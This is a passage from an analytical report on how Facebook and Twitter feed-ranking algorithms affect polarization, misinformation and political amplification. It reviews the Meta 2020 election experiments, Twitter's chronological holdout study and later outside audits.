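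Reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193 in the study's last two months, around the time of Meta's reversal. The researchers say the increase was confined to low- and medium-quality outlets, but they estimate similar rises for low-quality outlets (61%) and high-quality ones (57%), and only the rise at medium-quality outlets was statistically significant. High-quality outlets did remain at about half their long-run average, while low-quality outlets were close to theirs. Donald Trump also returned to office in those two months, and the rise in news relative to non-news pages was not statistically significant.

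### Does a series of flawed targets condemn optimization?

Four of the seven changes in the table had a known harm or cost, which may seem to favor the optimization explanation:

| Change | Old target | New target or rule | Harm that fell | Harm or cost that appeared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012 | Views | Watch time | Probably clickbait | Attempts to game video length | Company figures, no control group |
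| YouTube, 2016 | Watch time | Satisfaction signals | Unknown | Unknown | A spokeswoman's description |
| YouTube, 2019 | Satisfaction signals | Same, with borderline videos demoted | Recommended viewing of borderline videos | None documented | Company figure, no control group |
| Facebook, 2017–18 | One mixed feed | Separate feed for Pages | None shown | Lower satisfaction, relatively more false news | Company surveys without figures, publishers' counts |
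| Facebook weights, from 2021 | Predicted comments and shares | More negative feedback and surveys | Posts users didn't value | Less visibility for news of all kinds | Company survey without figures, reactions with a comparison group |
| Facebook topic rule, 2021–22 | Existing ranking | Same, with "sensitive" posts demoted | Political posts in feeds | Complaints about misinformation, losses for reliable publishers | Leaked documents without effect sizes |
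| Facebook, 2025 | Less politics | Politics treated more like other posts | Perhaps news outlets' lost visibility | Unclear | Two months of reactions |

However, several of these changes did not alter the metric that the ranking optimized. The six-country test changed which posts were eligible for ranking, and the topic rule demoted a whole subject. Any harm from these two changes is evidence against crude restrictions at least as much as against optimization.

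Where the metric changed, the metric explanation fits the results equally well. Clicks may have been a bad metric and watch time a less bad one, in which case a better metric could reduce the harm further. The optimization explanation implies that harm grows as a system optimizes the same metric more strongly, but none of these cases shows what happened at different strengths of optimization.

The best-known cases are also unlikely to be typical. The news-visibility study lists 399 changes that Facebook announced between 2016 and 2025, including new features and rules. Suppose a platform makes 100 changes and 10 go badly. If journalists write about eight of the failures and two of the successes, 80% of the changes the public reads about will be failures, though only 10% of all changes failed. Companies prefer to publish good results, which creates the opposite bias, but the two biases needn't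 cancel out.

None of the published evidence comes from a randomized comparison with reported effect sizes. Facebook may have had the data for one in 2021, when it applied its new ranking of political content to a small percentage of users. If it picked them at random, it could have compared their survey answers and exposure to misinformation with those of other users under the same political conditions. Stepanov and Gupta published only the direction of one survey result.

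## Time-ordered feeds and other Meta experiments in the 2020 US election

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta (then called Facebook) let outside academics run randomized experiments on its users and publish the effect sizes, which are missing from most accounts of the company's own tests. In the best-known experiment, the researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, similar to something Facebook had tried in 2018.

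### Company tests without ranking

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results from leaked documents. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), which quotes the report at length, engagement dropped significantly and users hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from Groups and twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. The researcher wrote that Facebook normally showed far fewer of those posts because users constantly complained about their quality.

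Facebook earned more money from these users because they scrolled further to find something interesting and saw more ads. Techdirt argued that a company interested only in profit would therefore consider switching ranking off, but conceded that annoyed users might eventually leave. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook test of a "semi-chronological" feed in which time spent had dropped 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. It is unclear whether this was the same test. If it was, people may have spent longer scrolling the feed but less time on Facebook as a whole.

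People in platforms' chronological holdout groups were still spending less time on the platforms and coming back less often after months or years. Users in Twitter's holdout group, which dates from 2016, saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with ranked feeds. The share of "marginally abusive" tweets in their feeds was about 8% higher.

Most of these holdout feeds weren't purely chronological, because they kept some quality filters and rules for variety. The tests measured effects only on the people reading the feeds. They are good evidence that ranking brings people back, but Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that time spent is a poor guide to whether users are better off. The rise in hidden posts is more informative, because hiding a post takes a deliberate click.

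### The chronological-feed experiment

The election experiments were part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which 17 outside academics worked with Meta's researchers. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes the terms of the collaboration. Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it couldn't censor the findings. The lead academics had the final say over the research and the text.

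The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Wagner judged the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some users a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranked one. Meta recruited consenting adults living in the United States in August 2020 through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. The researchers invited participants, who could withdraw at any time, to take five surveys, share data on their activity on the platform, and let software track their internet use elsewhere. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on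 Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The feeds changed on 24 September and returned to normal on 23 December, seven weeks after the election.

The researchers predicted that chronological feeds would reduce polarization, but also that people would know less about the campaign and take less part in politics.

Participants were unusually heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about 21% (1.37/1.73 = 0.79), close to the 20% that Cunningham and colleagues report. They give a fall of 10% for Instagram. Prithvi Iyer reports a fall of 73%, apparently by misreading the figure that compares the ranked-feed group with the average user. Participants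 spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Their TikTok use rose by 36% and their YouTube use by 20%.

The feeds also contained different posts. In the table, "untrustworthy" means a post came from a source with at least two reports of spreading misinformation, and "uncivil" means its language was classified as uncivil. The last column is the average share multiplied by the change.

| Platform and content | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed | Implied new share |
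|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Facebook, untrustworthy | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Facebook, uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Instagram, political | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| Instagram, untrustworthy | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Instagram, uncivil | 1.6% | No decrease | – |

These figures are shares of the feed, and people with chronological feeds also spent less time reading. If the number of posts they saw on Facebook fell by 21%, as their time did, they saw about a third more untrustworthy posts than the other group (1.688 × 0.79), 55% fewer uncivil ones, and 9% fewer political ones, even though the political share of their feeds rose. The 2018 test suggests that people scroll faster without ranking, in which case the number of posts fell by less than 21%.

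In Facebook's time-ordered feed, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences made up more of the feed. The ranked feed had therefore favored politically one-sided sources on both sides.

The fall in uncivil posts is evidence against the supply-and-demand explanation, at least in its strong form. The two groups followed similar accounts when the experiment began, so their choice of accounts can't explain why the ranked feed was so much less civil. The ranker must have picked more uncivil posts from what was available. But switching to a chronological feed can't show whether the metric or the optimization caused this, or whether users disliked those posts. Untrustworthy posts increased in the chronological feed, and they became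 the subject of a long dispute.

### How much the null results rule out

The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization (how far apart the two parties' supporters are on policy), political knowledge, or participation outside the platform, including voting. But people who had it liked, commented on and reshared fewer posts.

A related experiment gives a good idea of how precise these estimates were. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, recruited a similar number of Facebook users in the same way and over the same three months. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction on all eight main attitude measures.

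Even an effect of that size would be large compared with the yearly growth of polarization. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) quotes an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has risen by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would equal almost six years of that rise. If the chronological-feed estimates were about as precise as Nyhan and colleagues', the experiment could rule out a dramatic change in three months, but not a smaller one that would matter if it lasted or accumulated.

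The researchers suggested several reasons why attitudes might not have changed. Three months may be too short, particularly for people who had used Facebook for years and had many other sources of political news. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking still influenced what those friends saw and shared. Participants also still followed the accounts they had chosen under the old ranking. All of these would make an experiment underestimate any harm from ranking, but none is evidence that ranking caused harm.

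Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, recommend that surveys also ask about specific experiences, such as whether people recently saw a post that upset them, because settled attitudes rarely respond to short-term product changes. If those answers improved while polarization stayed flat, researchers would know the new feed was better in some respect. If neither changed, the null result would be more convincing.

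### The emergency measures in the ranked feed

Meta cited the chronological-feed paper to support its position that Facebook doesn't polarize Americans, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. In September 2024 *Science*, which had published the paper, printed a letter from critics. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the experiment's ranked feed was not the one Facebook normally used. During the study, Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, which the chronological-feed paper didn't report.

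Little is public about these measures. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by investigators for the House committee on the Capitol riot, has a section on how Facebook introduced and withdrew some of them. New Public's *Beyond Election Day* gives two examples. Facebook cut the number of invitations a group administrator could send from 100 to 30, and it automatically slowed the spread of posts that its software flagged as possible hate speech. The limit on invitations would have affected users in both halves of the experiment. A rule that lowers a post's rank would mainly have affected users with ranked feeds, and so would have affected the difference between the two halves.

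To estimate the size of the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a dataset from Meta of links shared on Facebook. They counted views of articles from more than a thousand news sources, which they classed as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Ratings from another company, NewsGuard, gave similar results. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds.

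The abstract of the letter published in *Science*, also titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, is more definite. It states that the emergency measures systematically reduced misinformation in the control group. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a before-and-after comparison, because the news also changed after the election. An accompanying editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), acknowledged, according to the Journal, that the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions.

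The researchers replied that the emergency measures limit how far the results generalize but don't make them invalid. Random assignment still made the groups comparable, so the reported difference is a sound estimate of the difference between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running that autumn. The researchers had also warned in their paper that results might differ outside a polarized campaign or with another ranking system. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, makes fun of this caveat as an admission that a different experiment might have given different results. The caveat also concerned testing some other alternative to the usual ranking, whereas the emergency measures altered the usual ranking itself.

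Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. The comparison is valid for late 2020. But people read the paper as evidence about Facebook's algorithm in general, and its conclusion that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of rising polarization encouraged that reading. How well the paper supports the broader claim depends heavily on whether the ranked feed was typical.

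The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or 59.1 units for every 100. If emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, its usual level would be roughly 59.1/0.76 = 78 units, and the usual gap about 22%. But the election fell on day 41 of the 91-day experiment, so if the measures worked only from then on, the average cut over the whole experiment was smaller.

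| Assumed effect of the measures on the ranked feed | Usual level (chronological feed = 100) | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 41% |
| 24% cut from 3 November | 68 | 32% |
| 24% cut throughout | 78 | 22% |

In every row, the ranked feed still has less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. To account for the whole gap, the measures would have had to cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 40.9% for all three months. If the 24% estimate is about right, the objection weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it.

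Strictly speaking, though, the two figures can't be combined in one calculation. Guess and colleagues measured untrustworthy posts as a share of everything in volunteers' feeds, and judged sources by reports of misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthy articles as a share of all *news* views across Facebook, counted only links that users had shared at least 100 times, and judged sources by an outside company's ratings. Their study period also ran eleven weeks beyond the end of the experiment. A wave of false stories about the election could have biased the 24% figure, since more misinformation would hide some of the measures' effect. The table also assumes that the measures did not affect misinformation in the chronological feeds. If they reduced it there too, the usual gap would be larger than the table shows.

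The measures also matter for interpreting the null results on attitudes. If they reduced the misinformation seen by people who kept the ranked feed, any harm from Facebook's normal ranking would have been harder to detect.

### Why switching off ranking also switches off demotions

Thorp and Vinson describe Facebook's default algorithm as one that orders posts in the way "most likely to keep users on the site". This description omits Facebook's integrity demotions, which lower a post's score. A chronological feed does not use scores, so Facebook could still delete a post or keep it out of the feed but could no longer move it down.

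Two very different algorithms could therefore have produced the gap that Guess and colleagues measured. The figures in this table are invented, except for the approximate ratio of 60 to 100.

| | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking alone | Engagement ranking with demotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: engagement promotes misinformation | 100 | 150 | 60 |
| Case B: engagement reduces misinformation | 100 | 80 | 60 |

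In case A, ranking by engagement increases misinformation by half, and demotions then remove 60% of it. In case B, ranking by engagement slightly reduces misinformation, and demotions remove a quarter of what is left. The experiment compared only the first and last columns, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about this study and the study of Twitter's holdout group. Both studies found more low-quality posts in the chronological feed, contrary to the pattern in other research, and both used a ranked feed that included quality signals.

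Chronological feeds also favor whoever posts most. If a user follows a friend who posts once a day and a page that posts 20 times, the page gets 20 times as many places in a purely chronological feed. Iyer and Schroeder point out that such a feed, with posts from every group and comments by every friend, has no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers". Facebook's pool of posts had developed with ranking in place, and a feed limited to friends' original posts would probably have given quite different results. Iyer and Schroeder conclude that a chronological feed is a poor baseline for judging the algorithm unless researchers explain which posts were eligible to appear in it.

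The share of uncivil posts was about 75% higher in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one (1/0.57), so any demotions that applied to them were not enough to cancel out the rest of the formula. This is the experiment's best evidence that Facebook's ranking did harm, and it is more striking because some of the emergency measures aimed to reduce hate speech. The pattern didn't appear on Instagram, so it may depend on features of Facebook such as reshares and political groups.

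### Removing reshared posts

Guess, Malhotra and Pan also led an experiment in which some Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. According to Prithvi Iyer, 193,880 people, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation, consented to take part in the research. Removing reshares reduced time on Facebook much less than removing ranking did. The group with normal feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares reduced time spent by about 5%. The researchers found no significant move to other social media.

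The share of political content in the feed fell by nearly 20%, and the share of political news fell by more than half. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, and participants clicked less on posts from partisan news sources. However, the reshared posts had included more trustworthy than untrustworthy news, and participants ended up knowing less about recent events. Polarization didn't change significantly.

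Iyer and Schroeder count this experiment as evidence that optimizing for reshares increases people's exposure to divisive content. It supports part of that claim by showing that reshared posts brought in a lot of political news and misinformation. But the researchers removed reshared posts from the candidate pool and left the formula for ranking everything else unchanged, so they didn't test how much the formula should reward a post for being likely to attract reshares. Facebook's removal of downstream MSI for civic and health posts is still better evidence on that question.

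The two changes would also have different side effects. If a friend reshares a local newspaper's report that the user would enjoy reading, it can't appear under the experiment's rule. A formula that gives no credit for expected reshares could still rank it highly because the user is likely to read it, comment on it or call it worthwhile. So although banning reshared posts reduced news knowledge, ranking them differently may not.

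### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues tested the idea that feeds polarize people by surrounding them with content from their own side. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. In the treatment group's feeds, the researchers lowered the rank of everything from friends, pages and groups that leaned the same way as the user, including posts unrelated to politics. They used the strongest demotion that didn't leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

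The treatment removed about a third of like-minded content:

| | Normal feed | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Posts seen per day | 267 | 255 |
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Posts from misinformation repeat offenders | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The final sample of 23,377 people used Facebook more than average and leaned somewhat Democratic, so the researchers weighted their answers to represent Facebook's users as a whole. On seven of the eight main attitude measures, the estimated effect was no more than 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. On the eighth, people's votes and opinions of candidates became slightly more consistent with their ideology, by 0.056 standard deviations, but this wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.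 None of the 272 estimates for particular subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, was significant either.

People in the treatment group were more likely to engage with a like-minded post when they saw one. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that users seek out congenial content and that an algorithm can't fully counteract this tendency, which would support the supply-and-demand explanation. But the ranker alone may have produced the pattern. A like-minded post needed a very high score to overcome the demotion, so those that remained were the ones people were most likely to engage with. Posts from the other side could now enter the feed with lower scores than before, and people engaged with those less often. Both changes would have happened even if people's tastes were unrelated to politics.

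For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. They acknowledge that increasing it could polarize people even if reducing it doesn't make them less polarized. They also couldn't measure the effects of participants' previous years on Facebook.

### Removing untrustworthy sources and political ads

The project's most recent result bears directly on the dispute about misinformation. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation from some participants' feeds for several months around the election. Exposure fell by about 70% on both platforms. Removing the posts had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of this content beforehand.

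If removing most content from untrustworthy sources had no detectable effect on beliefs, it isn't surprising that adding some in a chronological feed had none either. The typical user saw little of it to begin with. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney, reports that such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. Removing them took away about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day.

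About 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, these sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups. The experiment found no effect on heavy consumers of this content, but Rizoiu notes that the estimates for them are less precise.

Rizoiu also objects that the study counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice. Misleading posts from other sources counted as trustworthy and stayed in the feed. In research on COVID vaccines, unflagged misleading content had an estimated 46 times the total impact of flagged content. If election content was at all similar, the researchers removed most of the misinformation they could detect but only a small part of the misleading material. The result therefore applies only to known repeat offenders,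 and the emergency measures had already reduced what the control group saw from them. A more thorough removal might still not have changed anyone's beliefs.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment from the same election. From samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, researchers randomly chose participants and removed political ads from their feeds for six weeks. They detected no effects on knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

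### Paying people to leave

In the most drastic of these experiments, Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to deactivate their accounts. A random 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so that both groups experienced deactivation.

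In the following five weeks, 15–20% of the people paid to stay off the platform still used it on a given day, compared with roughly 90% before the experiment. The researchers adjusted for this use, so their estimates represent the effect of not using the platform at all.

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook | Effect of leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization (SD) | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
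| Issue polarization (SD) | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Perceived legitimacy of the election (SD) | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Political participation (SD) | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Turnout (percentage points) | Within about ±1.6 | Within about ±1.6 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Only the effects on participation are significant, and they come mainly from online activities such as posting about politics and signing petitions. The effect of leaving Facebook on affective polarization would be significant on its own (P = 0.049), but when a study tests many outcomes, one or two are likely to appear significant by chance. After Allcott and colleagues corrected for this, the effect was well short of their threshold for significance.

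Allcott and colleagues describe the effects on polarization as close to zero, which is fair for a five-week experiment. But 0.031 standard deviations is about as much as affective polarization rises in 18 months, and the confidence interval includes an effect as large as about three years' rise. Nobody knows whether the effect would have grown or faded with a longer deactivation. An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found a reduction of 0.10 standard deviations in issue polarization. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the particular issues they asked about, or from the large amount of political news outside social media in a presidential year.

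People who left Facebook became 0.098 standard deviations worse at recognizing real news events. They may also have become 0.042 standard deviations better at telling true claims from misinformation, but this wasn't significant after correction. So Facebook seems to have informed people and may also have misled them, much as reshared posts carried both informative and misleading news.

A change to the feed could have a larger effect than deactivation, even though deactivation removes every post. Leaving Facebook removes its benefits along with its harms, and people spend part of the freed time on other apps. The Facebook group spent about eight more minutes a day on social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat. A new ranking might also reduce polarization more than leaving does if it showed people posts that improve their opinion of the other side.

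### No test of a different objective

The experiments changed many things about what people saw, but in none of them did researchers give the ranker a new objective:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | How the remaining posts were in order |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Ranking switched off | Newest first |
| No reshares | Reshared posts removed | Facebook's usual formula |
| Fewer like-minded posts | Posts demoted by the politics of their source | Usual formula, with the demotion |
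| No untrustworthy sources | Posts by repeat offenders removed | Usual formula |
| No political ads | Ads removed | Usual formula |
| Deactivation | Account closed | No feed |

Removing reshares or untrustworthy sources changes the pool of candidate posts, and demoting like-minded sources adds a penalty. In all three cases, Facebook kept optimizing about as strongly for the same mixture of predicted engagement and quality signals. A chronological feed has no predictive objective. Ravi Iyer and Schroeder therefore argue that the first four studies didn't directly address the main criticism of social media, which is that optimizing for engagement rewards divisive content.

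A better test would have included more versions of the feed. One group could have had a chronological feed without the sources Facebook normally demoted, and another an engagement-ranked feed with no demotions, though the second might be hard to justify ethically during an election. Comparing these with the two feeds Guess and colleagues used would show how much of the difference came from engagement ranking and how much from demotions. A third group could have kept the demotions but changed the ranking weights, for example by giving no weight to predicted comments and reshares and more to predicted survey answers. If uncivil posts had fallen by 43% in that group too, Facebook could have had the more civil feed without giving up ranking, and the metric explanation would have had much stronger support.

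## Measuring political amplification on Twitter

Twitter began an experiment with a chronological feed four years before Meta did, and on far more people. When it introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological timeline to check how well the ranking worked. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked for Twitter, used this holdout group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to test whether ranking spread some parties' tweets further than others'.

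In June 2020, the holdout group contained 11,617,373 accounts. The comparison group, a random 4% of accounts with the ranked feed, contained 46,470,596. Many accounts belonged to bots or to people who had stopped using Twitter, and Huszár and colleagues report that only about 12% of the accounts logged in on a given day.

### How the ratio works

Amplification is how much further posts reach in a ranked feed than in a chronological one. The researchers counted a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day, they counted the users in each group who saw at least one tweet from a given set, such as all the tweets by one party's legislators. The ranked group was four times as large, so they multiplied the chronological count by four before comparing the two:

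**amplification = (ranked users reached ÷ (4 × chronological users reached) − 1) × 100%**

Suppose a party's tweets reach 5,000 people in the chronological group and 50,000 in the ranked group, which is four times as large. Amplification would be 0% if the tweets had reached 20,000 people in the ranked group. They reached 2.5 times that many, so the amplification is 150%.

The formula doesn't adjust for the total number of tweets people see. Users in the holdout group saw fewer tweets a day, so users with ranked timelines had more chances to come across any party. A positive figure for every party is therefore unsurprising, and the differences between parties are more informative.

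### Parties, politicians and news sources

The study covers 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. The researchers picked countries with enough Twitter users and good public lists of legislators' accounts. In each country, they compared the largest mainstream left-wing party with the largest mainstream right-wing party.

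Ranking amplified every party, and in six countries it amplified the right significantly more than the left. The gap was widest in Canada (43% for the Liberals, 167% for the Conservatives) and the United Kingdom (112% for Labour, 176% for the Conservatives). Only Germany showed no significant difference, in its case between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats. Leaving out senior members of the government made little difference to these results. Parties on the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to the common belief that ranking favors extremes.

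But when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Some politicians gained as much as 400% and others reached fewer people than they would have in a chronological feed. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once, however many of its politicians that user sees. In this invented example, each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles the reach of all four:

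| | Chronological reach (× 4) | Ranked reach | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each politician | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Party A, 150 ranked users see both politicians | 200 | 250 | 25% |
| Party B, no user sees both | 200 | 400 | 100% |

The right's advantage may therefore mean that ranking showed its politicians to a wider range of people, without giving the typical right-wing politician more reach than the typical left-wing one. But politicians within each party varied so much that the test on individuals could also have missed a modest difference.

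The results for American news are weaker. The researchers took about 100 million tweets linking to 6.3 million articles and sorted the outlets by political leaning, using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left (12%). With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had notably low amplification (10.5%), and the other groups differed little, although neutral outlets again got less. The two companies disagree most about which outlets belong on the left. Individual outlets don't fit a simple pattern either, since Fox News got more amplification than other outlets in its category, but Breitbart, which is further to the right, got less.

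### Three possible causes

Twitter published the results without an explanation. Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter wrote in a thread, quoted in Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’*, that finding out why the pattern occurred was "a significantly more difficult question to answer". The experiment compared two whole feeds. The ranked feed combined predictions of likes, retweets and replies with hand-written rules and some tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, and the researchers had no version with only one of these parts. Twitter had also used earlier results from the holdout to adjust the ranker, so the ranked feed kept changing.

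As in Meta's experiment, ranking also affected the chronological group through friends' retweets. The researchers expected this to shrink the measured differences and did not claim to have an unbiased estimate of ranking's effect.

One possible cause is that the ranker had learned that people respond to right-wing politicians, including by mocking them. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2021) explored this in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* Twitter users say a tweet has been "ratioed" when it gets more replies and quotes than plain retweets, which usually means people dislike it. The center scored tweets by members of Congress as follows:

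**ratio score = (quotes + replies − retweets) ÷ (quotes + replies + retweets)**

A tweet with 70 quotes and replies and 30 retweets scores 0.4. Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, Democratic senators who often blocked their own party's bills, had the highest typical scores in 2021, and the next 18 members were all Republicans. A ranker that counts scornful replies as engagement would promote high-scoring tweets, but the center acknowledged that it had no data on how the ranker treated them.

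Parties may also post differently, as Huszár and colleagues suggested. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* uses data from 2007 to 2019, more than 70% of it from before Twitter introduced ranking, so ranking can't have caused most of the differences it found. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tested this explanation on feeds from February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. They reused data from Milli and colleagues, who had collected ranked and chronological feeds at the same time from each of 806 Americans. Left-leaning participants outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one, so the researchers matched 188 from each side.

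Right-leaning accounts reached more participants in the ranked feeds, and left-leaning accounts reached fewer. A language model labeled tweets as "agitating" if they stirred up conflict. On average, agitating tweets made up 30% of a right-leaning account's posts, 22% of a left-leaning account's and 12% of a neutral account's. After adjusting for agitation, verification, attention from Musk and several other characteristics, the researchers found no remaining advantage for right-leaning accounts over neutral ones. But left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones, so these factors may not explain the whole gap between left and right.

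The third possible cause is the structure of the network, meaning who follows and interacts with whom. Musk's own account reached 94 of the 376 matched participants in their chronological feeds and 179 in their ranked feeds. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted also gained an average of 1.5 participants each. That was the largest effect in the study, and it favored the right because Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts and 28 left-leaning ones. But Efstratiou and colleagues can't tell whether the interactions or the wider reach came first. Musk may have replied to these accounts because the ranker was already showing them widely.

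The three causes can also work together, since an agitating post attracts replies, and a reply from a famous account attracts more replies. Twitter could have separated the causes by lowering the weight of predicted replies for a random group of users. If the right's advantage had shrunk in that group, the metric would have been at least partly responsible, because posts and followers would not have changed.

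### Outside audits, before and after the change of ownership

The holdout results describe the ranker Twitter used in 2020. Outside researchers, who have no access to a holdout group, have studied later versions by recording volunteers' feeds or creating artificial accounts.

In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), volunteers in France installed a browser extension that recorded the tweets on their screens. The main analysis covers 463 people in March and early April 2023. The researchers compared the tweets on each person's screen with everything published by the accounts that person followed. If an account wrote 10% of the published tweets and 15% of those on screen, its amplification was 50%. This measures an account's share of what someone saw, while Twitter's figures count people reached, so the two aren't directly comparable.

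Amplification depended on the volunteer's own politics:

| Volunteers | Tweets from like-minded accounts | Tweets from accounts to their right |
|---|---|---|
| Far left (51) | +21.8% | −11.2% (not significant) |
| Left and center-left (92) | +21.1% | −31.4% |
| Center-right (33) | −23.8% | +88.0% |

The 88% estimate has an error range of 31% to 168%, and there were too few far-right volunteers to analyze. These figures cover only tweets from accounts that people followed. Tweets from other accounts made up about 37% of the feed, and far-right tweets were two to four times as common in that group as among tweets from followed accounts. A feed could therefore favor the accounts a left-wing user follows and still shift that user's overall exposure to the right.

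The audit also found that tweets with insults, threats or obscenities made up about 2.2% of tweets published by accounts the volunteers followed, but about 3.3% of those shown on screen, a relative increase of 48.7%. These tweets drew more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other tweets, so a ranker trained to predict engagement could be expected to favor them. Twitter's earlier holdout data on abusive tweets had suggested the opposite effect. The ranker may have changed in between, or the two studies may have defined abuse too differently to compare. Bouchaud and colleagues' volunteers were also self-selected and used Twitter on a computer.

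Artificial accounts give researchers more control. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) covers the 2022 US midterm elections. Its audit accounts logged in twice a day from 2 to 25 November and recorded the first 50 tweets in each feed. Efstratiou and colleagues report a small but consistent skew toward right-leaning authors in the ranked feed.

The largest such audit, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024), ran from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. The researchers created 120 accounts on X in four groups of 30, which followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced mix, or nobody. The accounts collected 9.79 million tweets without liking or replying to any.

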